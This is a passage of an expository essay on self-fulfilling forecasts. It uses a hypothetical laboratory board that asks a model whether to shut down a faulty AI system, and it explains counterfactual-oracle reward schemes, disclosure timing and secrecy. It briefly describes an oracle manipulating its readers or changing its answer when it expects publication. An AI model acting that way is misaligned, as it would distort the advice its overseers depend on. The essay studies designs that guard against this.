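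The forecaster should probably report every correct forecast it can find, with its consequences, and leave the choice to people who are accountable for it. In the bank's case, almost everyone would choose 10%. A shutdown is more contentious because the laboratory gains if users stay, while some users may be safer if they leave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect using forecasts to steer people with the power of digital platforms over their users. A board that chose the forecast with the fewest departures would be using that power in its own favour, so a regulator or the users' representatives should take part in the choice.

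### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Zero-sum scoring can remove a forecaster's reason to steer a decision, but it doesn't stop readers from reacting to an honest answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a question-answering system, or oracle, only when nobody reads what it wrote. It works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, o, to a question about some measurable quantity, F.
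2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Call this event, an erasure, E.
3. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle a score S(F, o), such as −(F − o)².
4. Otherwise, the oracle's session ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If the probability of erasure is 5%, the expected reward is 0.05 times the expected score of an unread answer. An unread answer can't affect F, so the guarantee for proper scoring rules applies again, and the oracle does best by reporting E[F | E], the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers can't increase the reward, because the reward is 0 whenever someone reads the answer.

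The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction therefore earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on the answers people read. The correct public forecast for this company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

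At the laboratory, the oracle would forecast a loss of 20 from shutting down and 30 from continuing. If a board published those figures as a plain recommendation, the losses would be 35 and 32 instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if its best answer is the same whether or not people hear it. "Which action is better?" fails this condition because the best answer changes from "shut down" to "continue" once people hear "shut down".

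The laboratory would also have to carry out both actions at least occasionally to get figures for both. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. If the board always kept its model running when the board got no advice, the oracle would learn nothing about shutdowns. After an erasure, the board would also have to decide without asking a second oracle, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. If 5% of answers were erased, the oracle would need about 20,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, which is practical for daily business forecasts but not for one shutdown.

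Two later papers show how to represent or avoid the erasures. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, and makes the reward depend only on the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) confines the erasures to the world model the system uses for planning. People could then read every real answer, but the quality of the answers would depend on how well that model matched a world without the advice.

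Some warnings should describe what would happen without the advice. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that help prevent what they predict. "There is a 70% chance of a serious failure if nobody acts" is useful because somebody may act. The board needs more than this only because it must also know how publication would change the outcome.

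### Publishing figures instead of a ranking

A ranking gives the public the same signal whether the margin is 1 or 10. Published losses also show the size of the difference, which lets the reaction vary smoothly. Suppose the public's reaction, p, rises steadily from 0 when the published figures favour continuing by 10 units to 1 when they favour shutting down by 10. If the published margin in favour of shutting down is g, then p = (g + 10)/20, and the actual margin is

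14 − 17p = 5.5 − 0.85g.

The published margin is correct when g = 5.5/1.85, or about 3. The loss is then about 29.7 from shutting down and about 32.7 from continuing. This forecast is true once people have read it and gives the board a reason to choose, and no ranking can do both here. But the laboratory still loses almost 10 units more than it would in an orderly private shutdown, and finding the correct margin requires knowing how readers would react to every margin. If newspapers reported only which figure was lower, readers would be reacting to a ranking again, and the instability would return.

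Publishing the parts of the forecast separately is safer. The model can estimate the losses from each action if the public stays calm, rushes to leave or grows complacent. It can also give the chance of each reaction and the chance that the board will complete a shutdown. The loss estimates stay correct whichever reaction follows, and readers can tell doubts about the board from doubts about shutdown itself. Publishing the predicted chances of each reaction can still make them wrong, so the laboratory could keep those private and publish the rest.

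Publishing separate figures makes the message more complex, and Góis and colleagues warn that people may ignore a message with too many scenarios. They also consider publishing a snapshot of how things stood before the forecast, but readers may mistake it for a prediction of what will happen afterwards. The number of snapshots published before people act can also change the result. A laboratory could show a draft to a few hundred people and ask what they think it recommends. If most answered "shut down", publishing separate figures would have achieved little.

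### Changing when the public learns of the advice

**Delayed disclosure.** The laboratory could deposit the advice with an outside body on the day the model gives it, for release on a fixed date. The public could not react to the advice before then, but could later check that nobody had altered it. The release date has to be the same for either answer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that people can draw conclusions from silence when they know that someone has information and could disclose it. If the laboratory published "continue" at once but delayed "shut down", users would soon learn that silence meant "shut down". The main drawback of delay is that users have less time to protect themselves.

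The board could announce a decision rule in advance, stating what evidence would lead it to shut the model down, how much notice users would get and which providers would take them. This could reduce the harm that makes the ranking unstable. Publishing "shut down" added 12 to the loss from a shutdown through hasty migration and 3 through rivals' haste. If guaranteed places with other providers cut the 12 to 4, a public shutdown would have a loss of 27, against 32 for continuing, and "shut down" would still rank first after publication. Any cut of more than 3 would be enough if the loss from continuing stayed at 32. But a published rule may lead engineers to describe faults differently, and users may rush to leave when the evidence nears the threshold. The board may also be tempted to break the rule once the threshold is reached.

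**Random disclosure.** For less important decisions, such as withdrawing a single feature, several laboratories could toss a coin to decide whether to publish the advice before acting or seal it until later. The difference in average loss between the two groups would estimate the effect of early publication. If losses have a standard deviation of 40, an experiment would need about 112 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15. The results might not carry over to a full shutdown, which would get far more attention. People who read published advice might also change how they behave in cases where the laboratory sealed the advice.

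### Secrecy and accountability

In the running example, there is a strong case for keeping the advice private for a time. Publishing "shut down" early raises the lowest available loss from 20 to 32, and users who lose data in the rush bear part of that increase. Details of the fault could help attackers. The model might also change its answer if it expected publication, and the board would then not get the advice it had asked for.

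But users bear much of the loss and can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. Board members whose bonuses depend on the model could quietly ignore a recommendation to shut it down. Outsiders also need the prompts and answers to check the advice for bias, for example with the role-reversal test. And a secret may leak, probably at a bad moment and without the figures that would explain it.

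The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence on delayed publication. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would be made public, now after about five years. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after. They found signs that less experienced members prepared more carefully but also became more inclined to conform, and concluded that the first effect was probably larger. Delayed publication can therefore improve advice, though advisers still take future readers into account. The committee's members had careers to consider, so the result may not apply to a model.

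Whether secrecy is defensible depends largely on who is in danger. If the fault threatens people who could avoid harm by stopping use today, the laboratory should tell them at once, even if that causes a rush to leave. If the main danger is a disorderly exit, a delay of some months is reasonable, provided an outside body holds the advice and the board can't extend the delay. An immediate confidential report to a regulator keeps most of the benefit of secrecy, though the regulator must be competent and able to keep the report private.

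### One procedure for the laboratory

Suppose that the fault puts nobody in immediate danger and that the board hasn't yet asked the model anything. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Prepare the exit.** The board reserves places for users with other providers and signs a contract with a firm that will move their work and stop the servers. Suppose this raises the chance of completing a shutdown to 0.9.
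2. **Fix the publication date.** It announces that it will ask for the model's advice and release it six months later, whatever the answer. A regulator will receive a copy immediately and may publish it sooner if people are in danger.
3. **Ask for separate figures.** In a fresh session, the model forecasts losses of 20 from an orderly shutdown, 30 from continuing and 50 from half-measures, all with a calm public. It also estimates how a rush or complacency would change them.
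4. **Decide in private.** Allowing for half-measures, a shutdown has an expected loss of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23. If there is a 10% chance that a leak starts a rush, this rises by 1.5 to 24.5, while the loss from continuing rises by only 0.2 to 30.2. The board therefore chooses a shutdown. It would do so as long as the chance of completing one was above 71%.
5. **Announce the decision with its timetable.** Each group of users learns its moving date and its new provider on the same day that it learns of the shutdown.
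6. **Release the advice on the date already set.** The laboratory publishes all the figures, the board's reasons and the losses so far.

If the advice leaked before the board had met, and the preparations did nothing to calm the rush, an immediate shutdown would have an expected loss of 23 + 15 = 38, compared with 32 for continuing. The board should then keep the model running, publish the list of reserved places and reconsider once the rush had ended. If the board decided to keep the model running permanently, the advice would still become public after six months, and the board would have to explain why it had overruled that advice.
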